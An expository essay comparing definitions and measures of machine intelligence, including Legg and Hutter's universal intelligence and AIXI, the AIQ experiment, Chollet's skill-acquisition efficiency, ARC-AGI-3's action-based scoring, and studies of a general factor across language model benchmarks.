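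An agent needs more than memory to do well in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom, it can rest, which earns 2^(−*k* − 4) in cycle *k*, or climb, which earns nothing. In the cycle after a climb, it slides down regardless of which action it chooses and earns 2^(−*k*).

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest twice | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Climb, then slide | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

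An agent that considers only the next reward rests, because resting gives a small reward and climbing gives none. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards climbs. Over unlimited cycles, alternately climbing and sliding earns a total of 1/3, while always resting earns 1/16. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the agent that plans two steps ahead above the one that only remembers two steps back.

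Legg and Hutter are less sure where humans would fall on the scale. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, which doesn't help with an arbitrary stream of symbols. Legg and Hutter suggest that some machine learning programs might not be far behind humans.

### "Complex" or "a wide range"?

Deep Blue scores low on universal intelligence, but it seems to fit Goertzel's phrase if one ignores the need for variety, because winning at chess is a complex goal in a complex environment.

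Legg and Hutter discuss this difference in their survey of other definitions, starting with J. A. Horst, who distinguishes the information a system contains from its success "in a complicated environment". They comment that Horst's idea of success resembles theirs, except that he measures it in a complex environment rather than across a wide range of environments. They add that some other definitions take the same view, and quote Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" and Goertzel's "Achieving complex goals in complex environments".

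Legg and Hutter's only remark specifically about Goertzel is friendlier. He had claimed that an AI system he was developing could, given enough resources, perform arbitrarily well on the ordering of agents from which they derived their measure. They infer that he presumably didn't consider his definition significantly incompatible with theirs. A few lines later they call resource limits either superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence, but they are discussing definitions by Ray Kurzweil, Pei Wang and others, not Goertzel's phrase.

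Their inference about Goertzel is reasonable but limited. A machine that did nearly as well as possible in every environment would score highly under almost any definition. Two definitions that both rate such a machine highly can still differ in how they rate Deep Blue and a table learner.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and starts by giving each the weight 2^(−*K*). As observations and rewards arrive, it uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to shift weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them best. It then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

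Suppose there are only two environments, each with two doors and two cycles. In the first, which has a weight of 2/3, the left door always gives a reward of 1/2. In the second, which has a weight of 1/3, the right door always does. AIXI would start with the left door and switch if it got nothing. It would earn a total of 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second, so its score would be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.83. An agent that started with the right door and switched if it got nothing would beat AIXI in the second environment, but would score only about 0.67 overall. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that no agent earns more on average than AIXI under these weights, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

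AIXI scores highest because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that define the score. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top position is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence. Better evidence comes from proofs that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent could achieve this. In some environments no general agent can, because one early mistake permanently lowers the reward available, and an agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in cannot always avoid that mistake.

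Nobody can build AIXI or calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Finding the shortest program that prints a string would require checking what all the shorter candidates print. Some of them run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Any program that prints the string gives an upper limit on its complexity, but it may be impossible to show that no shorter one exists. Even if someone supplied all the complexities, planning would take too much computation. An agent that chose among four actions and looked 50 cycles ahead would have about 10^30 sequences of actions to consider, before counting the environment's possible responses.

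AIXI also cannot fully model a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, list this among the theory's shortcomings and mention a recent extension meant to address it.

They nevertheless use the score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with human-level AGI partway along, superintelligence further on and AIXI at the end. They say they are not using the score literally, and they do not calculate it for any system. They argue for a continuum partly because some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. The simplest of these algorithms need rapidly growing resources for each further gain, and all are still impractical.

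They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. A fair comparison would put AIXI against the model's architecture and training method, or give AIXI the same training data first. Similarly, anyone measuring a chatbot's universal intelligence would have to decide whether the agent was the trained chatbot or the process that produced it.

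### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

An agent's exact score cannot be computed, but testing the agent in a random sample of environments gives an estimate. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. If each bit is chosen by a coin toss, the chance of getting a particular program of *n* bits is 2^(−*n*). Shorter programs therefore turn up more often, so a plain average of the agent's results gives simpler environments more weight without anyone having to work out their Kolmogorov complexity. Every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, and the shortest adds the most.

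They adapted BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, for the reference machine. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle, the program read the agent's recent actions and then wrote a reward and an observation. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, which avoided the problem of programs that never stop.

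They also dropped the rule that rewards must total at most 1, because they could not check whether a program would satisfy it. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, each trial lasted a fixed number of cycles, and early and late rewards counted equally. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so every environment had an equally likely twin with the opposite rewards. An agent that ignores its rewards, whether it acts at random or in some elaborate way, gains in one twin what it loses in the other, so its expected AIQ is zero.

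Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random chose its actions at random.
- Freq tracked the average reward for each action and ignored observations.
- Q(0) was a standard reinforcement learning program, which learns the long-term value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) was a more general version of Q(0).
- HLQ(λ) was similar to Q(λ) but adjusted its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI was a practical approximation of AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

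Schaul and colleagues note that MC-AIXI had already learned to play reasonably well at several simple mazes and games, including tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man.

Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test, but MC-AIXI faced fewer because it took much longer to run. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents scored in the order listed, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored less, and MC-AIXI lost its lead while the others kept their relative positions. Its model of the world seemed slow to learn but eventually the most powerful. This bears on Legg and Hutter's arguments about simple agents, because an agent able to learn more can still score lower when time is short.

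When Legg and Veness let MC-AIXI simulate more possible futures before each action, its AIQ rose consistently. Letting it use a longer history seemed to stop helping past some point, but the results were too imprecise for them to be sure.

The sample also suggests which environments matter. Almost 40 per cent of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five were not very interesting. But a significant share had 20 or more, and by about 30 symbols many environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. Any single complex environment adds very little to an agent's score, as chess did for Deep Blue, but there are so many that together they can affect it.

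The experiment shows that one can turn the definition into a working test that ranks some learning programs sensibly. The ranking changed little when Legg and Veness altered details such as the number of symbols available, although they tried only one basic reference machine. They also tuned most of the agents to score as well as possible on this test, so those agents' scores reflect that tuning. All six agents were fairly simple programs, and few experts would dispute their order. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

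### A recent test for language models

Another way to avoid Kolmogorov complexity is to replace it with a similar measure that a computer can calculate. Levin's *Kt* complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 40-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 40 + 10, or 50 bits. A program's score rises the longer it runs, so a search for the lowest score can eventually stop.

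In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses this idea to test language models. The questions in his 1998 C-test, graded by *Kt*, required people to continue sequences of letters. The new version uses a language model as the reference machine, and its programs are prompts in ordinary language. For example, the prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces a sequence that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia. Each prompt is measured by the probability the model assigns to its words, given the part of the sequence already shown, and by how much text the model generates in carrying it out.

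Twelve language models took the new test, and they tended to do worse on questions with a higher *Kt*, with a correlation of −0.79. Their overall scores correlated at 0.76 with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks. So the theory can predict which questions will be hard for current systems without data on which models fail them, though twelve models are a small sample.

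The test covers less than universal intelligence does. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the original C-test was that the test taker only predicts a sequence and cannot influence what comes next, and this is also true of the new version. A model can do well on it without having to explore, or to give up a small reward now for a larger one later, as an agent must on the slide.

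## Who decides which environments and costs count?

Universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight, but an environment that takes ten symbols to describe in one programming language may take a hundred in another. Someone has to choose the language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, and that choice can determine which of two agents scores higher.

Someone also has to decide whether the time and computing power a program uses should count. If a program that needs a week in a data centre for each move plays as well as one that needs a second on a phone, Legg and Hutter would give both the same score. Other researchers include some kind of efficiency in their definitions of intelligence.

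### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Kolmogorov complexity has a standard defence against the first worry. Suppose *U* and *U*′ are both universal computers, so each can imitate any other computer. Then some program *q* makes *U*′ imitate *U*. If we put *q* in front of the shortest program that prints a string on *U*, then *U*′ will print the string as well. Therefore

*K*′(*x*) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *c*

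where *K* and *K*′ are the complexities of the string *x* on *U* and *U*′, and *c* is the length of *q*. The constant *c* is the same for every string, and swapping the machines gives a similar limit in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem. Legg and Hutter add that the constant will be small for reasonable machines.

In universal intelligence, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a hundred extra bits can change the weight by a factor of about 10^30. The same hundred bits would hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a billion-bit string. Even two bits can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a maze has a complexity of 10 bits on one reference machine and 12 on another, while a card game has 12 on the first and 10 on the second. The invariance theorem holds here with a constant of 2. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game,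 and agent B does the opposite. If these are the only two environments, A scores nearly three times as much as B on the first machine, and the reverse is true on the second.

The theorem is more useful for prediction than for choosing actions. A program that predicts a sequence of bits using the weights 2^(−*K*) makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine raises that limit only by a constant. The program receives the next bit whatever it predicted, so the evidence eventually corrects its starting weights. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its starting weights imply that an action would be disastrous, it may never try the action and so never learn otherwise.

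### Reference machines that ruin AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015) show how serious this is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where they construct reference machines on which AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, behaves absurdly.

Their main construction starts with any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it gets no reward from then on, a condition they call "hell". They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight.

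While AIXI does nothing, the threatening environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so no observation can count against the threat. Suppose the threatening environment starts with a weight of 0.5 and the usual mixture with 0.005. AIXI will keep assigning the threat a probability of about 99 per cent. It will therefore expect a reward of less than 0.01 from any action other than doing nothing, even one that would earn the maximum in the usual mixture. AIXI will continue to do nothing as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from inaction.

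The same method can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

Excluding machines that need a long program to imitate a normal one would not rule out the rigged machine in the example above. By Leike and Hutter's count, that machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the original. For the original to imitate the rigged machine, the extra length is roughly that of a description of the original machine and the policy, and the policy "do nothing" has a short description.

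A second construction gives all agents the same score. Suppose AIXI has two possible actions and maximizes reward over only the first *m* cycles. The machine reads the first *m* bits of each program as instructions for swapping the two actions, one bit per cycle. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so any choice the agent makes has the same effect as a coin toss, and AIXI scores the same as a random agent.

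The scores are just as easy to manipulate. We can push AIXI's score as close as we like to the minimum by building AIXI on a rigged machine while keeping the original measure. We can also keep AIXI and rig the measure, putting 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action earns the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Any policy that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest score available if the measure is built on the right machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

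### A guarantee that every agent meets

AIXI had another claim to superiority, which did not depend on weights. Hutter had proved that it was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weak because other agents can still do better in the environments people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's self-driving system would drive much better, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

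Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if we consider all computable environments. For example, if a rival does better than an idle agent in some environment, then at some point the rival must act where the idle agent, after the same history, does nothing. We can define a second environment that reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does nothing at that point and no reward to an agent that acts. This environment is computable because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. The rival does worse there, so it does not match or beat the idle agent in every environment.

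The convergence proofs that Legg and Hutter cited for AIXI are also limited. Leike and Hutter report that a rigged AIXI can get stuck on one of several slot machines, as long as that machine pays something. One guarantee still holds in environments where the agent can see the state and no move makes any part permanently unreachable, provided the agent plans ever further ahead.

AIXI fails in these cases because it explores too little. The researcher Tor Lattimore designed a version that explores more. Whichever reference machine it uses, its average performance approaches the best still available to it. But it has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where rewards are low and nothing better is available.

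### Choosing the weights anyway

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the ranking of agents could depend on the reference machine, and suggested allowing only machines with few internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and reported that the choice did not much affect the order of their simple agents. Legg and Veness's results with the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient are consistent with this, though they tested only variations on one machine.

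This is a reasonable answer to the rigged machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. Legg and Veness paired every environment with a twin whose rewards are reversed. This would also stop anyone from rigging the measure against AIXI's first action, because the environment where that action leads to hell would have an equally weighted twin where it leads to the maximum reward. But a machine could still give most of the weight to chess and a version of chess that rewards losing.

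Nobody has found an objective way to pick out the natural machines. Markus Müller imagined universal machines that simulate one another at random, with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the programs they need. He looked for a stable distribution to determine how much weight to give each machine, but none exists. Requiring short translations to and from some trusted machine doesn't help either, because someone has to choose that machine.

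Another option is to state the weights openly, as Goertzel does in his pragmatic general intelligence. A score then measures intelligence relative to those goals and environments, and anyone who disagrees with the ranking can examine the weights. A company can still choose weights that favor its product, but checking whether the ranking holds under other plausible weights partly guards against this. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment on a list, it ranks at least as high under any weights for that list. The theorem about Pareto optimality means, however, that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. People with different weights can therefore be certain of agreeing on a ranking only if they first agree to exclude some environments.

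The obvious environments to keep are those that people live and work in. A hospital or a car maker would find a score based on these more useful, and an agent could earn credit for the kind of knowledge that AIXI lacks. But this gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of not tying intelligence to any species or culture, and a machine that excelled at problems no human could understand would get little credit for it.

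### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether human abilities are broad enough to be called "general". Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his reasoning that people are general only over the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they can't imagine. He gave chess as an example of human limits, because people lack the memory to search enough possible moves.

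Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

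Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) answered for LeCun's side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They accept the distinction between universal and general intelligence but deny that humans have either, because people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

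Hassabis's argument from Turing machines would also apply to an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory, which could compute anything computable but isn't intelligent without suitable software. What a brain could learn with unlimited resources is also a poor guide to what a person can learn in a lifetime.

Counting all possible problems is no better as a guide. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts has to cover about a million combinations, so there are about 2^1,000,000 such rules. Nearly all of them are as patternless as a list of a million coin tosses. No person or machine that had seen half of the answers could do more than guess the rest, so human failure on such problems is not evidence of specialisation.

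Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method does better than any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, and add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. Legg and Hutter had already answered the first argument by pointing out that their definition doesn't weight environments equally. The second argument overlooks the weighting too, since a finite number of environments carries nearly all of the total weight. Besides, the definition provides a scale, which can be useful even if no real system reaches the top. Feasibility matters more for Goldfeder and colleagues because they want a goal for AI research.

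The two sides disagree more about whether "general" means all tasks or many than about what people can do. If it means all, LeCun is right, and no real system is general. Humans easily qualify under the looser meaning, but someone still has to decide which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps in human skills. Their definition requires the same decision, because judging which tasks are important means choosing how to weight them.

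### Is it wrong to count resources?

Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

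The first half of this argument is weak. A definition that leaves out time would rate two programs equally if both obeyed the limits of reality and earned the same rewards, even if one took a second for each move and the other took a century. The example of the rat is more persuasive, but it shows only that brain size doesn't count. If two students solve the same problems, one in ten minutes and the other in ten hours, most people would call the first brighter. When people judge intelligence, they seem to count some costs, such as time and the number of examples a learner needs, and disregard others, such as energy and brain size.

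Legg and Hutter do count one of these, since their measure rewards fast learning, which they describe as a kind of data efficiency. They also consider computational efficiency a key goal for AI, and object only to including it in the definition.

The AI researcher Pei Wang does make limited resources part of the definition. In a 1995 sentence that Legg and Hutter quote, he defines intelligence as an information-processing agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Taken literally, this excludes AIXI, which has unlimited computation and so never has to decide what to ignore. It also means a system shows intelligence only on tasks that exceed its resources. A program that has stored the best move for every position in tic-tac-toe doesn't need to adapt, so its perfect play is not evidence of intelligence in Wang's sense.

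Scarcity deserves to be taken this seriously because much of what we recognise as thinking, such as using rules of thumb or deciding what deserves attention, would be unnecessary for an agent that could consider everything. Goertzel similarly believes that, because resources are limited, real minds depend on different learning processes helping one another when they get stuck. But Wang's sentence gives no way to measure how insufficient the resources are, or to rank two systems that both adapt.

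### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a more measurable form of efficiency in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, accounting for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. High skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because a designer can produce it by building in the answers or supplying huge amounts of practice.

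The scope is the set of tasks on which we judge the system. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, including any knowledge its designers put in. Experience is what it takes in while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in which we test the system differ from those it has practised. In a much simplified form, the score for one task is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

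and the overall score averages over the scope.

Suppose three programs reach the same skill at a new board game, so a tournament would rank them as equals. The generalisation difficulty is 12 for each, in some common unit. The first has priors of 2 and experience of 4, so its efficiency is 12/6, or 2. The second has the same priors but needs experience of 46, so its efficiency is 12/48, or 0.25. The third has experience of only 2, but its designers built in a strategy guide that raised its priors to 46, so its efficiency is also 0.25.

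Chollet limits his scope to human-like intelligence and grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. He thus states openly which tasks count, although Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms. A harder problem is that nobody can easily measure a language model's priors and experience, since it was trained on a large part of the internet.

Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, illustrates the difficulty. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every task was new, so for years systems that relied on memory failed. But companies can generate and solve millions of similar tasks and train their models on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this has happened, deliberately or not. When its staff tested Google's Gemini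 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last move. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

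The designers try to hold most of Chollet's terms constant so that they can count the remaining one. To equalise priors, the games rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and other agents. They use no words, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". To limit earlier experience, each game must differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers check whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions, and treat that as a sign that the games are too alike. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026).

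What remains is the experience a player needs within the game, and ARC Prize Foundation measures it in actions. Ten members of the public try each game, and it qualifies only if at least two of them finish it. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it by how few actions they took, and use a performer near the middle as the baseline, such as the third best of five. If that person took *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for the level is

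*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The cap of 1.15 limits how much a system can gain by finding a shortcut. Squaring penalizes wasted actions. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions the AI takes | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 40 | about 6% |
| 50 | 4% |

In official tests, the designers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4 per cent.

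Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, and fails the fifth. It earns only a quarter of the fourth level's weight, so it scores 6/15 + 4/15 × 0.25, or about 47 per cent. A game's score cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, and the final result is the average over all the games.

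*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which describes the plans for the benchmark, treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning, and expresses hope that the score will allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between humans and AI systems. The comparison is clearer than a list of wins, but it depends on several choices by the designers. They square the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. They also reject any game that people can't solve, which limits the benchmark to problems within human ability.

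People can also give a model priors from outside. After studying a few of the benchmark's public games, researchers working with it built a "harness", software that guides a model through the games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored zero without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, it scored zero both with and without the harness. ARC Prize Foundation concluded that such scores partly measured the intelligence of the people who built the harness, and it left these scores off the official leaderboard at the benchmark's release.

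### Success by brute force

A system might play these games as efficiently as a good human but spend a week in a data centre before each move, simulating millions of possible games. Legg and Hutter's measure would give it full credit, because their environment waits for the agent to act. Goertzel's efficient measure would divide its success by the huge amount of computation it used, giving it a very low score. Chollet's definition would rate it highly if it learned from little experience, because his definition doesn't count computation. Under Wang's definition, the result would depend on whether even a data centre was too small for the task.

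The system would score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize Foundation recognises time and computation as resources, but it counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool use. The leaderboard shows the cost of each run on a separate axis. However, the benchmark's public competition has a nine-hour limit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. The system would run out of time there before its first move.

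ARC Prize Foundation argues that counting actions penalises brute force, by which it means blindly trying many options, but this is true only of options tried in the game itself. A system that presses keys at random would score almost nothing, while one that builds an accurate simulation of the game can try a billion options in the simulation without lowering its score. Building the simulation from a few observations may well deserve credit. But the search that follows could be as blind as that of the program that won the first ARC contest in 2020, which solved about 20 per cent of the tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

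The definitions disagree more sharply about a giant look-up table. Leike and Hutter show that a table of AIXI's choices for a long enough initial period would score almost as high as AIXI itself, since later rewards count for very little. If the agent could receive one of ten possible observations in each cycle, a table covering 50 cycles would need about 10^50 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Legg and Hutter accept this result, saying they do not care whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Under Chollet's definition the table would be an enormous prior, so its efficiency would be tiny, and in Wang's sense it would not adapt at all.

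Legg and Hutter's measure ignores cost, which is sensible for someone worried about what a machine could do, because a system that can do something only at great expense can still do it. The expense matters to someone deciding whether to use the machine, but it is better to report it separately than to include it in an intelligence score. If the score were success divided by cost in dollars, a program's score would rise whenever the price of electricity fell, even if the program hadn't changed.

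## What is the general factor g, and do AI systems have one?

Every definition so far needs someone to decide how much each task counts. Psychologists who study *g*, the general factor in human test scores, instead give many people the same tests and calculate the weights from how the scores correlate, although someone still has to choose the tests. Researchers have recently done the same with language models, using benchmarks as the tests. They usually find a strong general factor, but it is much less clear what the factor measures.

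### How a factor comes out of test scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with how finely they could distinguish musical pitches. Children who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others, even when the tasks had little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold, and have since found it in many populations.

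Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, mental arithmetic and puzzles with shapes, and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. We put each test on a scale with a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Now we look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. The three tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each, and the variance of the sum is

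(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2

The three 1s are the variances of the tests, and the 6 × 0.5 comes from the three pairs of tests, each counted twice. This weighted sum, called the first principal component, has 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds.

If every pair of *k* tests has a correlation of *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 would give 55 per cent, and three uncorrelated tests would still give 33 per cent. A percentage therefore means little unless we know how many tests there were.

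Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that each score depends partly on a shared factor and partly on influences specific to the test, including luck. In the example, the shared factor accounts for only half of the variance, because two tests have a correlation of 0.5 when the same factor accounts for half of the variance in each. The principal component accounts for two thirds because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Studies of AI models use both methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

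In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, as Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. General factors from sets of tests that different psychologists built independently correlate above 0.95 with one another. A person's score on the factor also helps predict their education, health and job performance.

### Differences within a population

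Like an IQ, *g* describes how people compare with one another, so the correlations it is based on would not change if everyone gained ten points on every test. If everyone scored the same on each test, there would be no correlations and so no *g*, however high the scores were.

A strong general factor does not show that the test-takers have broad abilities. Suppose we time a hundred pocket calculators, with processors of different speeds, on addition, multiplication and division. Those with faster processors will be faster at all three, so a single factor will explain nearly all the variance in their times, even though none of them can do anything except arithmetic.

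Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, a score on *g* is relative to a sample of individuals and a set of tests. Psychologists have good reasons to treat *g* as a useful measure of people, but those reasons come from a century of studying people, so researchers who find a similar factor in language models have to establish separately what it predicts.

### Why do people's scores correlate?

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that is supposed to cause it. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen explained it as processing speed or the efficiency of neurons, and others have explained it as a network that links the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. On all these views, people with more of the capacity do better on every test.

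Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any such capacity. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 150 equally important elements and each of our three tests uses 100 of them. If each pair of tests shares a different set of 50 elements, then any two tests have half their elements in common and a correlation of 0.5. The first component again accounts for two thirds of the variance, even though no element contributes to all three tests. A more recent version, process overlap theory, also attributes the correlations to mental processes that different tests share.

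Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities help one another develop. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what a teacher says about arithmetic, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Even if these abilities were uncorrelated at birth, they would become correlated as children grew up.

The correlations between tests fit all three explanations, so they cannot show which is right. But the explanations differ on what an intervention would do. If mental energy causes *g*, increasing it should raise every score. In the example with 150 elements, strengthening any one of them would raise scores on only two of the three tests.

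### The general factor in language models

Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to the abilities of language models. Kearns (2025) describes their study in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Using results from 29 models on 34 tasks, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The factors were not independent, since comprehension correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models.

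Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut this to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. They expected the results on 12 benchmarks to fall into categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a hierarchy of human mental abilities. Those categories did not fit well, but a general factor that affected every benchmark, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, did. The general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what the models had, because the results looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

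Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the most recent of these samples in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. It contains scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks, which covered science, programming, competition mathematics, following instructions, reading long documents and using tools. They found only one factor to keep using parallel analysis, which compares the real results with random data and keeps only the factors that are stronger than chance would produce.

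That factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, averaged over the ten benchmarks. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. The highest loading was 0.943, for a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, so the factor explains 89 per cent of the variance in that benchmark. The lowest was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where the factor explains 59 per cent.

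| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor with 66%, and a narrower one |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | One dominant factor or three large ones, depending on the method |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% |
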